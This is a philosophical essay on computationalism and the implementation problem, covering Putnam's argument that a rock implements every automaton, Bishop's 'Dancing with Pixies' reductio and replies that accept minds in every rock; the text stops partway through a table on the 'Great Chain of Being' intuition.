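# Accepting minds in every rock: computationalist replies to the implementation problem

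## The argument from computation to minds in every object

Computationalism is the view that implementing the right computation is sufficient for a conscious mind, whether neurons, silicon or clockwork carry it out. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the view its modern form in the 1960s. He observed that the same computing machine can be built from many different materials, and that the same psychological state, such as pain, can occur in very different organisms. He concluded that the best explanation was that a psychological state is a state of an abstract machine.

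In 1988 Putnam argued against computationalism, the view he had founded. His argument depends on what a physical object must do to count as carrying out a computation. If the conditions are loose enough, a rock carries out every computation, including whichever one is sufficient for a mind, so computationalism implies that the rock has a conscious mind. This is the implementation problem. Some computationalists respond by setting stricter conditions. A computationalist could also keep the theory and accept that the rock has a mind, but should then understand exactly how the argument reaches that conclusion.

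The minds in question have phenomenal consciousness, the philosopher Ned Block's term for felt experience, such as a tickle, a pain or the look of something red. In *A Cognitive Computation Fallacy?*, the computer scientist Mark Bishop (2009) frames the argument in these terms. A machine might sort red things from blue ones without feeling anything, and nobody would be troubled if a rock also sorted things in some far-fetched sense. Pain is different, because whether something is in pain seems to be a fact about it that doesn't depend on who is observing.

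### Computations and the objects that carry them out

A computation is an abstract thing. *Computational Implementation* (2016) makes the point about the models that scientists use to describe computing systems, such as Turing machines and finite state machines: they have no location in space or time, and they do not cause anything. Implementation is the relation between such an abstract thing and a physical object that really carries it out. What this relation requires is in dispute. Giunti (2017), in *What is a physical realization*, found no shared definition of it among philosophers, or among cognitive scientists and AI researchers. ("Realization" is Putnam's word for implementation.)

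The argument uses a simple kind of abstract machine, the finite state automaton, which has a finite list of states and rules saying which state follows which, given the input. Bishop borrows an example that Alan Turing published in 1950. It has three states, Q1, Q2 and Q3, and its input is a brake. With the brake off, Q1 leads to Q2, Q2 to Q3, and Q3 back to Q1. With the brake on, the machine stays in its current state. One can build the machine as a wheel that turns 120 degrees at each tick of a clock unless the brake holds it, with a lamp that comes on in state Q3.

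A trace is the sequence of states that an automaton passes through on one run with fixed input. The rules of Turing's machine let it either stay in Q1 or move on, depending on the input, but a trace has no branches because the fixed input determines each step.

Saying that the wheel implements the automaton also requires a mapping, a rule that assigns physical states of an object to states of a computation. The natural mapping assigns position 1 to Q1, position 2 to Q2 and position 3 to Q3. But nothing about the wheel makes this the only correct mapping. Position 1 could instead stand for Q2, as long as the other labels shift to match, and the wheel would still step through the states in the right order.

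Putnam never spelled out his conditions for implementation, but the philosopher David Chalmers (1996) reconstructs them in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* for an automaton without input. An object implements the automaton over some period if there is a mapping f from its physical states to the automaton's states that meets the following condition. Whenever the object is in a physical state p during the period, this causes it to pass into a physical state q, and the automaton's rules lead from f(p) to f(q).

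This account doesn't depend on what a computer is made of, and computationalists usually count that in its favour. John Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, thought it should have worried them. He collected their own examples of computers built from water pipes, trained pigeons, and cats, mice and cheese. A carburettor can be made of brass or steel, he remarked, but nobody claims it could be made of pigeons, because it has to produce a particular physical effect. A computer, he argued, only needs states to which someone can assign 0s and 1s, and everything has such states.

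Searle used the wall behind him as an example. Some pattern of molecule movements in it, he said, has the same formal structure as Wordstar, a word-processing program, so the wall is running Wordstar. If the wall is big enough, it is running any program, including any that a brain runs. He used the example again in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). Searle gave no method for finding the pattern, though Putnam did, and he allowed that a tighter definition of computation could probably block the result. His deeper objection was that 0s and 1s exist only relative to somebody who assigns them, unlike physical features such as mass.

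### Putnam's construction

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam claimed to prove that every ordinary open system realizes every abstract finite automaton. Rocks, walls and nearly everything else of ordinary size are open systems, meaning that outside influences can reach them.

The proof rests on an assumption about physics that Putnam called the Principle of Noncyclical Behavior. It states that an open system is never in the same total state twice. The total state includes every detail of the system's physical makeup. Putnam argued that gravitational and electromagnetic signals from natural clocks reach every open system, so its state differs from one moment to the next.

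We can divide a rock's history between 12:00 and 12:07 into seven one-minute intervals. We call the set of all total states that the rock passes through in the first minute s1, the set for the second minute s2, and so on up to s7. We then choose an automaton, such as Putnam's, which alternates between two states, A and B, and therefore has to run ABABABA. We say that the rock is in condition a when it is in s1, s3, s5 or s7, and in condition b when it is in s2, s4 or s6. If we map a to A and b to B, the rock's sequence over the seven minutes, abababa, is the run of the automaton.

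The same recipe works for any automaton without input. One writes down, in order, the states that its rules prescribe, and assigns them as labels to the successive states of the rock. When the automaton returns to an earlier state, the label for that state covers one more collection. The cognitive scientist Ron Chrisley explains in *Why Everything Doesn't Realize Every Computation* why it matters here that the rock never repeats itself. If s2 and s3 shared even one total state, a rock in that state would be in A and B at once, and an automaton can be in only one state at a time.

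Putnam still had to show that being in a *causes* the rock to go into b. He appealed to the continuity of electromagnetic and gravitational fields, which implies that only one of the total states the rock passes through in the seven minutes fits the conditions at its boundary at a given moment. Someone who knew those conditions could therefore work out the rock's total state and then, using the laws of nature and the later conditions at the boundary, everything that follows.

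This is the weakest part of the proof. Chalmers objects that Putnam isn't entitled to assume the later boundary conditions, since they already include whatever will affect the rock from outside in the next minute. Chrisley thinks Putnam's notion of a cause is too permissive. If a man's face twitches just as he drops a stone on a glass, the twitch is as good a cause of the breakage as the stone by Putnam's standard. Chrisley also doubts that physical systems never repeat a state, and suspects that Putnam can guarantee that they never do only by using the time to tell states apart.

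These objections weaken the argument less than one might expect. Chalmers himself points out that a rock will pass reliably from each state to the next if it contains a clock, meaning any part that goes through a series of states regardless of its surroundings. He thinks most physical systems probably contain one. Bishop first presented his own version of the argument in the 2002 chapter *Dancing with Pixies*. He replaces Putnam's open system with a counting machine, in which being at one number causes the move to the next, and can leave the rest of the construction unchanged.

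Input is a more serious obstacle. To implement an automaton that responds to input, an object has to receive inputs and produce outputs in the right pattern. Putnam accepted this and settled for the narrower result that any system with the right pattern of inputs and outputs implements the automaton, whatever goes on inside it. Chalmers uses two machines to show how odd this is. One outputs zero for every number it receives. The other tests whether the number is prime and then outputs zero either way. By Putnam's reasoning, anything that implements the first machine also implements the second. Putnam took his result to show that a computational theory of mind collapses into a theory about outward behaviour. But a rock does not behave like a person or a robot, so this version of the argument no longer implies that a rock has a mind.

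### One trace of one machine

Bishop revives the argument about the rock with a weaker claim. Putnam originally claimed that every open system implements every finite automaton. Bishop claims only that, over a finite time, every open system implements the trace of an automaton on input specified beforehand. He thinks this is enough, since a robot that feels something would feel it in the course of one run, on the input it actually receives.

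His example uses Turing's machine. The machine starts in Q1, with the brake on for two ticks and then off for three, so its trace is Q1, Q1, Q1, Q2, Q3, Q1. A second wheel has six positions, starts at position 1 and moves on by one at every tick. Positions 1, 2, 3 and 6 count as Q1, position 4 as Q2 and position 5 as Q3.

| Moment | Brake at the next tick | Turing's machine | Six-position wheel | Rock |
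|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | Q1 | position 1 | s1 |
| 2 | on | Q1 | position 2 | s2 |
| 3 | off | Q1 | position 3 | s3 |
| 4 | off | Q2 | position 4 | s4 |
| 5 | off | Q3 | position 5 | s5 |
| 6 | (run ends) | Q1 | position 6 | s6 |

Under the mapping, the second wheel has gone through the same trace. The mapping also covers the lamp, by counting position 5 as "lamp on" and every other position as "lamp off". The second wheel needs no brake, because whoever drew up the mapping already knew when the brake would be on.

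The last column replaces the wheel with a rock. By Putnam's principle, the rock is in a different state at each of the six moments. If we map s1, s2, s3 and s6 to Q1, s4 to Q2 and s5 to Q3, the rock has also gone through the trace. Bishop counts the steps as causal, reasoning that being in s1 causes the rock to enter s2, and so on down the column.

The rock supplies only six distinct states in a certain order, and the mapping supplies the rest. There are 3⁶ = 729 ways to assign three labels to six states, so the same six states can be mapped to 729 different sequences. Turing's machine could produce only 96 of them, given three possible starting states and a brake that is on or off at each of five ticks. The other 633 break its rules, but the rock's states can be mapped to them just as easily. For a program big enough to be a candidate for a mind, the numbers would be enormous, but the method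 would be the same, with the time divided more finely or extended.

Someone had to run Turing's machine first and copy the result into the mapping. Douglas Hofstadter, replying to Searle in 1981, dismissed such after-the-fact mappings as "not science". Bishop answers with a robot that looks at a red square and reports seeing red. Run the robot once and record its states. Then run it again on exactly the same input, either by storing the same pixel values in its memory or by moving the robot and its surroundings into a simulation. The second time, we know in advance which states will occur. A computationalist who credits the first run with an experience of red can hardly deny it to the second, so it cannot matter whether anyone knows the states beforehand. This seems right, but it does not remove the suspicion that, in the rock's case, all the interesting structure is in the mapping.

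Bishop uses a single logic gate, the elementary component of a digital circuit, to reply to the objection that a real computer has its computational states in itself, whereas a rock has them only because somebody reads them in. The gate has two inputs and one output. Each is at 0 or 5 volts, and the output is at 5 volts only when both inputs are. If 5 volts means "true" and 0 volts means "false", the output is true only when both inputs are true, and the gate computes AND. If 0 volts means "true" and 5 volts means "false", the output is true whenever at least one input is true, and the gate computes OR. Measuring the voltages can't establish which function the gate computes. Bishop thinks the same holds for whole programs. A program that plays chess against a human opponent could run a strip of coloured lights in an art exhibition if it were wired up differently.

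However, the gate example shows less than the argument about the rock needs. A mapping for the gate has to be correct for all four combinations of inputs, which leaves only a narrow choice about what the gate computes. Even if one labels the three terminals independently, the gate can be read as only eight of the sixteen possible functions of two inputs, and "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one input is true, is not among them. Bishop concedes in a footnote that the choice narrows further as circuits become more complex. The mapping for the rock is not constrained in this way because it only has to fit one sequence of events.

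### The reductio

Bishop calls his argument "Dancing with Pixies". A pixie is a conscious mind that an ordinary object would host only because its states can be mapped onto the right computation. The argument is a reductio, which rejects a claim because something false or absurd follows from it. Bishop gives the short form in a later essay in *Consciousness and Creativity*: if a suitably programmed computer has phenomenal states, then panpsychism, the view that consciousness is present throughout the physical world, is true; so if we reject panpsychism, we must reject the claim about the computer. The full argument, with its intermediate steps, is as follows.

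1. There is a computation such that whatever implements it is phenomenally conscious, purely because it implements it. (This is computationalism, which Bishop assumes in order to refute it.) Suppose that a robot implements the computation and has an experience of red.
2. Over a finite time, and with its input fixed, the robot goes through a single trace.
3. For every open physical system, such as a rock, there is a mapping under which the system goes through that same trace.
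4. A system that goes through the trace under some mapping implements the computation in every respect that matters to consciousness.
5. So the rock has an experience of red, and so does every other open physical system. (This follows from 1 to 4.)
6. The conclusion in 5 is so implausible that we should give up computationalism rather than accept it.
7. So computationalism is false.

Bishop argues that premise 2 also covers programs that make random choices, because any such program can be split into a source of random symbols and an ordinary automaton that takes those symbols as input. Once the input is fixed, so are the random choices.

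Premise 3 is Putnam's construction, restricted to a single trace. It requires only that the mapping exist, in the sense that a very long list of pairs exists whether or not anyone writes it down. Replying to Searle, Chrisley distinguishes the fact that somebody interprets an object in a certain way, which is about the observer, from the fact that the object *can* bear that interpretation, which is partly about the object. The argument for pixies requires only the second kind of fact.

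Bishop thinks that even if the reductio works against robots, it does not work equally well against human brains, which also pass through a series of states. It applies to the brain only if we assume that the brain is a discrete-state machine and is conscious because of its computations. Someone who holds that consciousness belongs to the brain's physical processes has no reason to attribute it to a rock.

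Those who want to keep computationalism have to deny a premise other than 1, and they usually deny premise 4. Chalmers holds that the rock does not implement the computation, because it would not have gone through the right states had the input been different. Bishop replies in *Counterfactuals cannot count* that branches the robot never takes cannot affect what it feels. Chrisley holds that implementation requires genuine causation and real inputs and outputs. If either Chalmers or Chrisley is right, the conclusion in 5 does not follow, and computationalists need not accept it.

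Philosophers who accept the pixies grant premises 1 to 4 and deny premise 6. They disagree about how much such minds count, and about whether a mind found in a rock under some mapping belongs to the rock, to the mapping or to mathematics. They agree that the existence of the pixies is no reason to abandon the theory. They can hold this because Bishop's reductio ends in a claim that he considers implausible, rather than in a contradiction as a mathematical reductio does. A pixie would also make no difference to anything the rock does. Chalmers described the same choice in 1996. He wrote that if Putnam's result held, we would have to embrace an extreme form of panpsychism or give up the principle that the right computation is enough for a mind, but he denied that anyone had to choose. Bishop gives up the principle. Philosophers call it biting the bullet to keep the principle and accept the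 panpsychism.

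## What accepting the conclusion commits a computationalist to

Bishop calls his conclusion panpsychism, but the word covers claims of very different strength. It can mean that the smallest parts of matter have simple experiences, or that simple devices such as thermostats do because they process a little information. Bishop's argument leads to the much stronger claim that every ordinary object hosts every possible mind, including minds as complex as ours. This claim can be called "panpanpsychism", with "pan" ("all") doubled because it puts all minds in all objects. A computationalist who is willing to accept panpsychism may be accepting far less than the argument requires.

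### Simple experience in matter and in thermostats

A review of *The Mental as Fundamental* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews defines conventional panpsychism as the view that matter's smallest components, whatever they turn out to be, have conscious experiences. Panpsychists disagree about whether anything between those components and ourselves, such as a neuron or a brain hemisphere, has experiences too. A panpsychist can therefore deny that a rock has a mind, just as someone can deny that a crowd is conscious while believing that everyone in it is.

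The main reason for holding the view is that physics describes how mass and charge relate to other things, but not what they are in themselves. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers develops Bertrand Russell's idea that experience, or some precursor of it, could fill this gap and underlie the causal relations that physics describes. Chalmers calls this panpsychism "outrageous", in quotation marks, and argues that it is less unreasonable than people suppose. Its hardest problem is to explain how countless microscopic experiences add up to one like ours, which seems smooth and unified, when a collection of tiny experiences ought to be "jagged". He leaves that problem open, and thinks the key to a fundamental theory more likely than not lies elsewhere.

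The thermostat is part of a related proposal in the same book, which Chalmers sums up as "experience is information from the inside; physics is information from the outside." A thermostat distinguishes a room that is too cold from one that is too hot, and the difference affects what it does next. Chalmers suggests that there may be experience wherever there is information of this kind, with very simple experience accompanying very simple information.

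He had already defended the idea that a thermostat might have experience, in a commentary on Dan Lloyd's "What is it Like to Be a Net?". He argued that there must be systems with simple experience between those with rich experience and those with none. He imagined a creature whose injuries leave it able to perceive only the difference between hot and cold. It would still feel hot and cold, and a thermostat seems to model that experience. The comparison is suggestive, but it holds only if that one distinction is all that matters, because the creature still has most of a brain and the thermostat has none.

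*Consciousness as a Biological Phenomenon* quotes Chalmers as writing that anyone who finds the idea of a conscious thermostat crazy owes us an explanation of why. He went on to suggest that there may be experience even in the expanding and contracting states of a rock, though not necessarily experience that the rock has. Searle objected that a thermostat lacks the structure that consciousness requires. Chalmers replied in The New York Review of Books that this was the point in dispute, since nobody knows what structure consciousness requires. He concluded that panpsychism is counterintuitive but that we cannot rule it out at the start of inquiry.

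### Every mind in every object

If Chalmers's suggestion about information is right, a rock expanding in the warmth of the sun has an experience about as simple as the expansion. Bishop's conclusion implies that the same rock has every experience a computation can produce, including those of sitting an examination and breaking a leg, and that none of these has anything to do with the sun.

The arguments for simple experience do not support accepting minds in every rock. The argument from physics relies on properties matter has in itself, whereas a pixie depends on a pattern the rock's states have under a mapping, so adding pixies to the world would not explain what mass is. The argument from the continuum puts thermostats near the bottom because they do so little. A rock with a human mind would be near the top with us, and we cannot reach it through a series of gradually simpler systems.

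Chalmers's idea of information also excludes the mappings that Bishop needs. For Chalmers, two physical states carry different information only if the difference between them affects something else. In the example of Turing's machine, the mapping assigns four of the rock's six states to Q1. But nothing in the rock responds to those four in one way and to the other two in another, so the grouping exists only in the mapping.

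The point about the burden of proof does carry over, because nobody has shown directly that pixies do not exist. That leaves the possibility open but gives a computationalist no reason to believe in them. Such a reason has to come from computationalism itself.

Panpsychism and panpanpsychism are also logically separate. A panpsychist who thinks that electrons have experiences can reject computationalism, and then has no reason to expect a human mind in a rock. A computationalist who accepts that there are minds in every rock can still deny that an electron has experiences in virtue of its intrinsic nature. Panpanpsychism implies that rocks host every mind, including simple ones if those are possible, but a rock could host a simple mind without hosting every mind. In his book, Chalmers argues that the right computation is sufficient for "rich conscious experience like our own", and notes that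 this argument does not depend on his panpsychist suggestions. He can say so consistently because he denies that a rock implements the computation.

### Why Lycan declines

Bartlett (2012), in *Computational Theories of Conscious Experience*, describes a dilemma that can make panpanpsychism look tempting. A computationalist can avoid counting rocks and pails of water as computers by requiring, as Chalmers does, that a computer be sensitive to input in the right way. But Tim Maudlin (in 1989) and later Bishop argued that this requirement conflicts with the intuitive thesis that a system's conscious experience depends only on the physical activity that goes on in it. The requirement implies that two systems with exactly the same activity could differ in experience because of what one of them would have done in other circumstances. In 2008, Colin Klein proposed a way to keep both the requirement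 and the thesis, but Bartlett argues that it fails.

Somebody who accepts panpanpsychism does not face this conflict. She can say that actual activity settles which experiences occur, without adding a requirement about input, because any activity with enough distinct states is sufficient for all of them. This is an advantage over the usual computationalist replies, but a fairly weak one, since activity that produces every experience everywhere no longer explains the difference between one experience and another.

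Even the philosopher William Lycan declines to go this far. Lycan is a functionalist, someone who defines mental states by what they do, and he has accepted many odd consequences of functionalism. Block objected that, under functionalism, the population of China as a whole might have feelings if its members signalled to one another as neurons do. Lycan did not think this refuted the theory.

The pail of water comes from a case that Lycan discussed in the 1980s and credited to Ian Hinckfuss. A pail of spring water sitting in the sun is full of microscopic activity, and for a moment some of it might happen to match the program of a human being. Lycan responded by requiring that the parts of a mind have functions in the sense that a heart has the function of pumping blood. The currents in the pail have no such functions, so the pail has no mind.

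Lycan's refusal is informative because a general dislike of strange conclusions cannot explain it. But it doesn't show that a computationalist should also refuse. His condition goes beyond computation, so anyone who thinks the right computation is sufficient cannot use it.

### Moravec's rock-minds

The roboticist Hans Moravec accepted minds in rocks on the basis of an argument close to Putnam's. *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence* (Moravec 1998) starts from a simulated person in a simulated world, running on a computer that gives no outward sign of what it is computing. The computer could store its data in any format and run at any speed without the person noticing. A weather simulation is useless unless somebody can turn its numbers into pictures of clouds, but a simulation that contains its own observer doesn't need anyone outside to interpret it.

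Moravec then argues that for a process to encode a simulation, there must be some way of decoding it. Since a decoding that is impractical today may become practical later, he sees no obvious place to draw a line and proposes to accept every decoding that is mathematically possible. One such decoding is an enormous table that lists a view of the simulated world for each state of the process. For any process, including the mere passage of time, and any sequence of views, some table maps the process to those views. So anything can count as a simulation of any possible world.

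He applies this to the atoms jostling in a rock. With the right "playbook", he writes, we can see them as the operation of a complex, self-aware mind. He thinks we will probably never find such minds, because the interpretations of a rock that yield only chaos vastly outnumber the rest. But he holds that the "rock-minds make complete sense to themselves" and that, to them, we are lost in chaos.

Moravec had published an earlier version in the magazine Telepolis in June 1996, six years before Bishop's *Dancing with Pixies*, and it already included the table and the conclusion about possible worlds. In a mailing-list post, *Alternate deductive route to the existence of all universes* (1999), he described his book *Robot* as deriving the equal reality of all universes from the position that robots can be conscious. He and Bishop make nearly the same inference from computationalism, but Bishop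 thinks the result refutes computationalism, while Moravec considers it a discovery.

Moravec refuses to draw a line between easier and harder decodings, but the lack of a sharp boundary doesn't show that the easiest and hardest decodings are alike. A practical decoding extracts information from a computer, whereas the table used to decode a rock has to contain all of that information in advance.

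Moravec (1999), in *Existence as Ascription*, offers an example that might close the gap. An experimenter builds a conscious AI inside a virtual world, along with a box that translates its states so he can talk to it. He dies on the way home, and the box is destroyed with him. The computer keeps running, though nobody suspects that it contains a mind. Later, people find his notes and rebuild the box, and the AI tells them about its life in the meantime. Moravec concludes that the AI had been its own observer all along. He reasons that anyone who admits interpretations that exist only for the observers they contain must also admit every possible interpretation that contains a self-aware observer, and he accepts this consequence.

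The example supports the first half of this. If the AI was conscious before the accident, losing a translating box could hardly have made it unconscious. But the rebuilt box gets the AI's story from the computer, where a continuous process has been storing memories. A box that produced such a story from a rock would have to supply the story itself. One can therefore agree with Moravec about the abandoned computer without extending the point to rocks.

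Moravec's view also differs from Bishop's conclusion because he thinks minds exist as abstract relationships, as numbers do on Plato's view, and that a robot or a brain is only a way of "peeking at them". He admits the moral implications are alarming. If the suffering exists anyway, someone who builds a detailed simulation of people in pain is only looking at it, and Moravec concludes that such builders "are not necessarily more wicked than authors of fiction with distressed characters". He still thinks it is worse to mistreat people than characters in books, but only because the consequences for our own future are greater and harder to reverse.

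### Smith, Disagreeable Me and Bishop

The reply that appeals to intuition and quantum mechanics comes from an exchange between bloggers, which Bishop joined. Mike Smith, who writes the blog SelfAwarePatterns, watched a talk by Bishop at the request of the pseudonymous blogger Disagreeable Me. In his post *Panpsychism and definitions of "consciousness"*, Smith took Bishop to be defending the view that everything in nature is at least slightly conscious. He objected that this view would teach us little, since we would still want to know how an animal's consciousness differs from a proton's.

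Disagreeable Me replied that Bishop's argument was that every reasonably complex object implements every algorithm at once, and that it did not concern glimmers or Chalmers's panpsychism. Bishop then explained that he had meant the panpsychism as a consequence that was absurd "for me, but perhaps not everyone". He granted that his argument has no force against people who are content to accept it, though he thought that accepting it would explain nothing.

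Smith still imagined a milder possibility, that a rock might eventually go through the right states by chance, probably long after the heat death of the universe. Disagreeable Me answered that there is no need to wait, because if Bishop is right, it is happening in every rock now. A computationalist can easily accept a freak event in the remote future, but minds in every rock at every moment are harder to accept.

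Disagreeable Me's 2016 survey of the debate includes a short passage on "accepting the pixies", which he reported Smith had at one point suggested. In his summary of the argument, we have little reason to trust our intuition about such matters, and nature need not be sensible, just as quantum mechanics doesn't seem sensible. Disagreeable Me is a computationalist himself, but he rejected the suggestion because he thought the absurdity of the pixies would outweigh any reason for keeping the theory.

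Smith answered in the comments that he had no trouble accepting the pixies, but that it was "probably more accurate" to say he accepted their "potential existence". In his view, a pixie comes into existence only when somebody develops the enormous description needed to find it in the rock. Disagreeable Me replied that it is enough for the description to be possible. Smith pointed out that every computer program is possible too, yet both men had earned a living by turning possible programs into actual ones.

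The comparison with programming misses Bishop's point. A program that nobody has written is not running anywhere, whereas Bishop claims that the rock is already running the program and only the key for reading it is missing. When Disagreeable Me pressed him, Smith conceded that he rejected the pixies "strictly as posited by Bishop".

His March 2016 follow-up post on SelfAwarePatterns, *Are rocks conscious?*, confirms this. Smith begins with a rock that warms up during the day and cools at night. If we map each temperature to a time, the rock becomes a clock. On a cloudy day the clock is wrong, so we adjust the mapping for clouds, and then for rain and wind, until the mapping itself takes in data and does calculations. Smith concludes that in such cases the mapping implements the clock or the mind, and we then attribute it to the rock. He is not inclined to regard rocks as conscious and does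 not worry about breaking them. But he concedes that there may be no objective line between a mapping and an implementation, and that whether a system is conscious may therefore be subjective.

Disagreeable Me's summary does not describe Smith's position, because potential pixies are compatible with no rock ever having had a mind. Moravec's position is closer to the summary, because he thinks rock-minds are real whether or not anyone finds them, but he does not think they exist because of the rock.

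### What full acceptance asserts

A computationalist who accepts Bishop's conclusion as he states it, including where and when the minds exist, asserts the following.

- Every open physical system hosts a mind for each run of each computation that is sufficient for one, and hosts them all at the same time. This applies to a rock and to each half of the rock. A human brain hosts all of these minds in addition to the one we normally attribute to it. It is unclear how to count them, because different mappings can find the same run in the same rock, and the argument does not settle whether that makes one mind or many.
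- The minds are of every kind that a finite automaton can produce in a finite time. Some are simpler than an insect's and others more complex than ours, and they include minds in bliss and minds in agony. What they experience has no connection with where they are. A rock on the sea bed hosts a mind that seems to itself to be at a picnic.
- The minds are in the objects, in whatever sense a robot's mind is in the robot. They exist while the object passes through the relevant states, and they do not depend on anyone's writing down a mapping or being able to.
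- The minds have no influence on what the objects do beyond that of the physical states themselves. They cannot learn about their surroundings either, because the mapping fixes their input in advance. Nor could anyone rescue them by smashing the rock. The fragments would go on passing through distinct states, and some mapping would turn those states into the rest of the same experience.

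## How much our sense of absurdity counts as evidence

Most people who hear this list find it absurd, and Bishop expects them to give up computationalism for that reason. The simplest way to keep the theory is to deny that finding something absurd is good evidence against it. Disagreeable Me's summary of the case for accepting the pixies begins with this thought. The full argument runs as follows.

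1. Bishop's reductio refutes computationalism only if it is absurd to suppose that ordinary objects host pixies.
2. The only support for calling this absurd is intuition, meaning that the idea strikes us as absurd before anyone has given a reason.
3. Intuition is an unreliable guide to which things are conscious.
4. So the reductio gives us little reason to abandon computationalism.

### How unlikely the pixies have to be

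The reductio needs some premise about absurdity, because minds in rocks contradict neither computationalism nor any observation. It is enough that the pixies are harder to believe in than the premises that lead to them, even if they aren't outright absurd.

According to premises 2 to 4 of the reductio, a rock implements every computation in the sense that matters to consciousness, because a suitable mapping exists. Call this the mapping premise. Suppose someone's credence in computationalism (her degree of belief, from 0 to 1) is 0.7, and her credence in the mapping premise, given that computationalism is true, is 0.8. If both are true, there are pixies. Her credence that both are true is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so her credence in pixies must be at least 0.56.

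She therefore can't hold these views and also say that pixies almost certainly do not exist. To keep her credence in pixies at or below 0.05, she has to lower her credence in computationalism or in the mapping premise. Her credence in computationalism can be at most 0.0625 if she keeps 0.8 for the mapping premise, and her credence in the mapping premise can be at most about 0.07 if she keeps 0.7 for computationalism.

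She could also lower both. Suppose she has no other reason to believe in pixies, and her doubt about them affects the premises only because they lead to pixies. Her original credences were 0.56 that both premises are true, 0.14 that computationalism is true without the mapping premise, and 0.30 that computationalism is false. When the 0.56 shrinks to 0.05, the other two keep their ratio and grow until they add up to 0.95. Her credence in computationalism then falls from 0.70 to about 0.35, and her credence in the mapping premise, given computationalism, falls from 0.80 to about 0.14. With these starting numbers, disbelief in pixies counts much more against the mapping premise than against computationalism. This favours Chalmers and Chrisley, who reject the mapping premise, over Bishop, who rejects the theory.

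Her odds on pixies fall from about 1.27 (0.56 against 0.44) to about 0.053 (0.05 against 0.95). To justify this, she needs evidence that is about 24 times as likely to turn up if there are no pixies as if there are. The rest of the argument depends on whether a sense of absurdity can be evidence nearly that strong.

### What Bishop means by "implausible"

Bishop appeals to scientific knowledge as well as intuition. In his 2009 paper, he writes that panpsychism "has come to seem an implausible view" against the background of "our immense scientific knowledge of the closed physical world" and a widespread desire to explain everything in physical terms. Replying that intuition is unreliable does not answer the appeal to scientific knowledge. A claim can feel odd, contradict itself, or fit badly with the rest of what we know, and a defence against one of these complaints may not work against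 the others.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has come close to charging another theory, the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, with contradiction. The theory holds that a system is conscious to the extent that it integrates information, and it implies that some simple grids of logic gates are more conscious than people. Aaronson argued that we learn what "conscious" means from clear cases, which include people and exclude rocks. A definition that makes DVD players conscious has therefore failed, just as an account of heat would fail if it made boiling water colder than ice. *Panpsychism, intuitions, and the great chain of being* (Roelofs and Buchanan 2018) discusses this objection and compares the doctrine that all fundamental physical entities are cats, which no one could assert while still using "cat" to mean cat.

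They reply that each of us can fix the meaning of "conscious" from our own case, as having states like *this*. When we explain the word by contrasting people with rocks, as we often do, the contrast may only direct attention. If I teach someone the word "square" by pointing to one part of a screen and saying "not here" about the rest, the absence of squares elsewhere doesn't become part of the word's meaning. This reply works at least as well for pixies. Bishop supposes that the rock would have the same experience of red as the robot, so calling the rock conscious doesn't stretch the word to cover something less than experience, and the claim isn't a contradiction, though it may be false.

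Pixies, the minds that computationalism would put in every rock, are compatible with a closed physical world, in which every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause, because they make no difference to what a rock does or to any measurement. Bishop's complaint about the fit with physics applies more naturally to panpsychists who give matter an extra fundamental property. If computationalism is true, the physical states a rock already has are enough for a pixie. And a desire to explain everything physically, however widespread, is not evidence about what exists.

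The complaint is stronger when it draws on the evidence connecting consciousness with particular activity in particular brains. Anaesthetics, dreamless sleep and blows to the head interrupt consciousness. If the mapping premise is true, an anaesthetised patient's brain still hosts every possible mind. A computationalist can accept this without denying that the patient is unconscious, since none of those minds is the patient's. But the medical evidence gives us no reason to expect those minds, and a theory that puts vast numbers of minds where we observe no sign of any seems extravagant.

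The philosopher David Lewis faced a similar charge because he held that every possible world is as real as ours, including worlds with talking donkeys. In *Counterfactuals* (1973), he replied that a good theory should posit few *kinds* of thing, but that he saw no reason to limit the number of things of each kind. We already believe in one world, and we already believe in minds, so if Lewis is right, it is no objection to a theory that it adds more of either. Many philosophers think he goes too far. A detective who can explain a burglary with one burglar has some reason not to suppose that there were forty. But the detective would add burglars to explain something, whereas pixies follow from premises that the computationalist accepts for other reasons. If the number of pixies is evidence against anything, it is evidence against those premises, and the earlier calculation suggests that we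 should doubt the mapping premise first.

### The incredulous stare

Lewis reported that many colleagues met his theory of possible worlds with an "incredulous stare", which he said he could not refute. In *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986), he conceded that the theory disagreed sharply with common sense and counted this against it. He thought the theory was still worth accepting because the worlds helped him explain possibility, counterfactuals, properties and the contents of thought.

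A computationalist who wants to defend minds in every rock as Lewis defended his possible worlds has to say what theoretical benefit they bring. Lewis's worlds do the explaining in his theory, whereas computationalism would explain just as much without minds in rocks. Computationalism itself may have great benefits, but a version that accepts these minds should be compared with the nearest theory that has the same benefits without them. Chalmers's version, with its stricter condition on implementation, looks like such a theory. Unless his condition fails, nobody needs to accept minds in every rock to keep the benefits of computationalism.

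The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues more generally, in *The Crazyist Metaphysics of Mind* (2014), that every metaphysics of mind conflicts with common sense somewhere once its supporters work it out in detail. Materialists, who hold that everything is physical, have trouble explaining why a large organised group such as the United States is not conscious. Dualists, who believe in immaterial souls, have to say which animals have them and how a soul moves a body. Idealists deny that there is a material world independent of minds. Schwitzgebel suspects that common sense is inconsistent on these matters, in which case no consistent theory can respect all of it. If he is right, something bizarre must be true, so we can't dismiss a theory merely for being bizarre.

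Roelofs and Buchanan give more examples. Integrated information theory implies that almost every free-floating atom is conscious but that the parts of a human brain are not. If consciousness is identical with a particular kind of brain process, then aliens who behave exactly as we do may feel nothing. If only some fundamental particles are conscious, a perfect copy of a person made of antimatter might have no experience.

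Schwitzgebel's argument helps the computationalist less than she might hope. Even if every theory is bizarre, some may be more bizarre than others. Roelofs and Buchanan point out that the standard counterexamples to theories based on function are hypothetical and often contrived, like the nation whose citizens imitate neurons, whereas panpsychism conflicts with our judgements about real, everyday things. A computationalist who accepts pixies gives up this advantage. Schwitzgebel himself thinks we should not be confident in any of the options, since all of them are bizarre and none has decisive support. Someone who agreed would be unlikely to start with a credence of 0.7 in computationalism.

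### The Great Chain of Being

Anyone who claims that intuition is unreliable about consciousness needs to explain what the intuition is and where it comes from. Roelofs and Buchanan call it the "Great Chain of Being" intuition, after the traditional European ranking of creatures. It is a pattern of judgements, which they describe in five levels.

| Level | Examples | What most people think |
|---|---|---|
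| 1 | awake adult humans | certainly conscious |
| 2 | birds and mammals, infants, adults who are dreaming | probably conscious |
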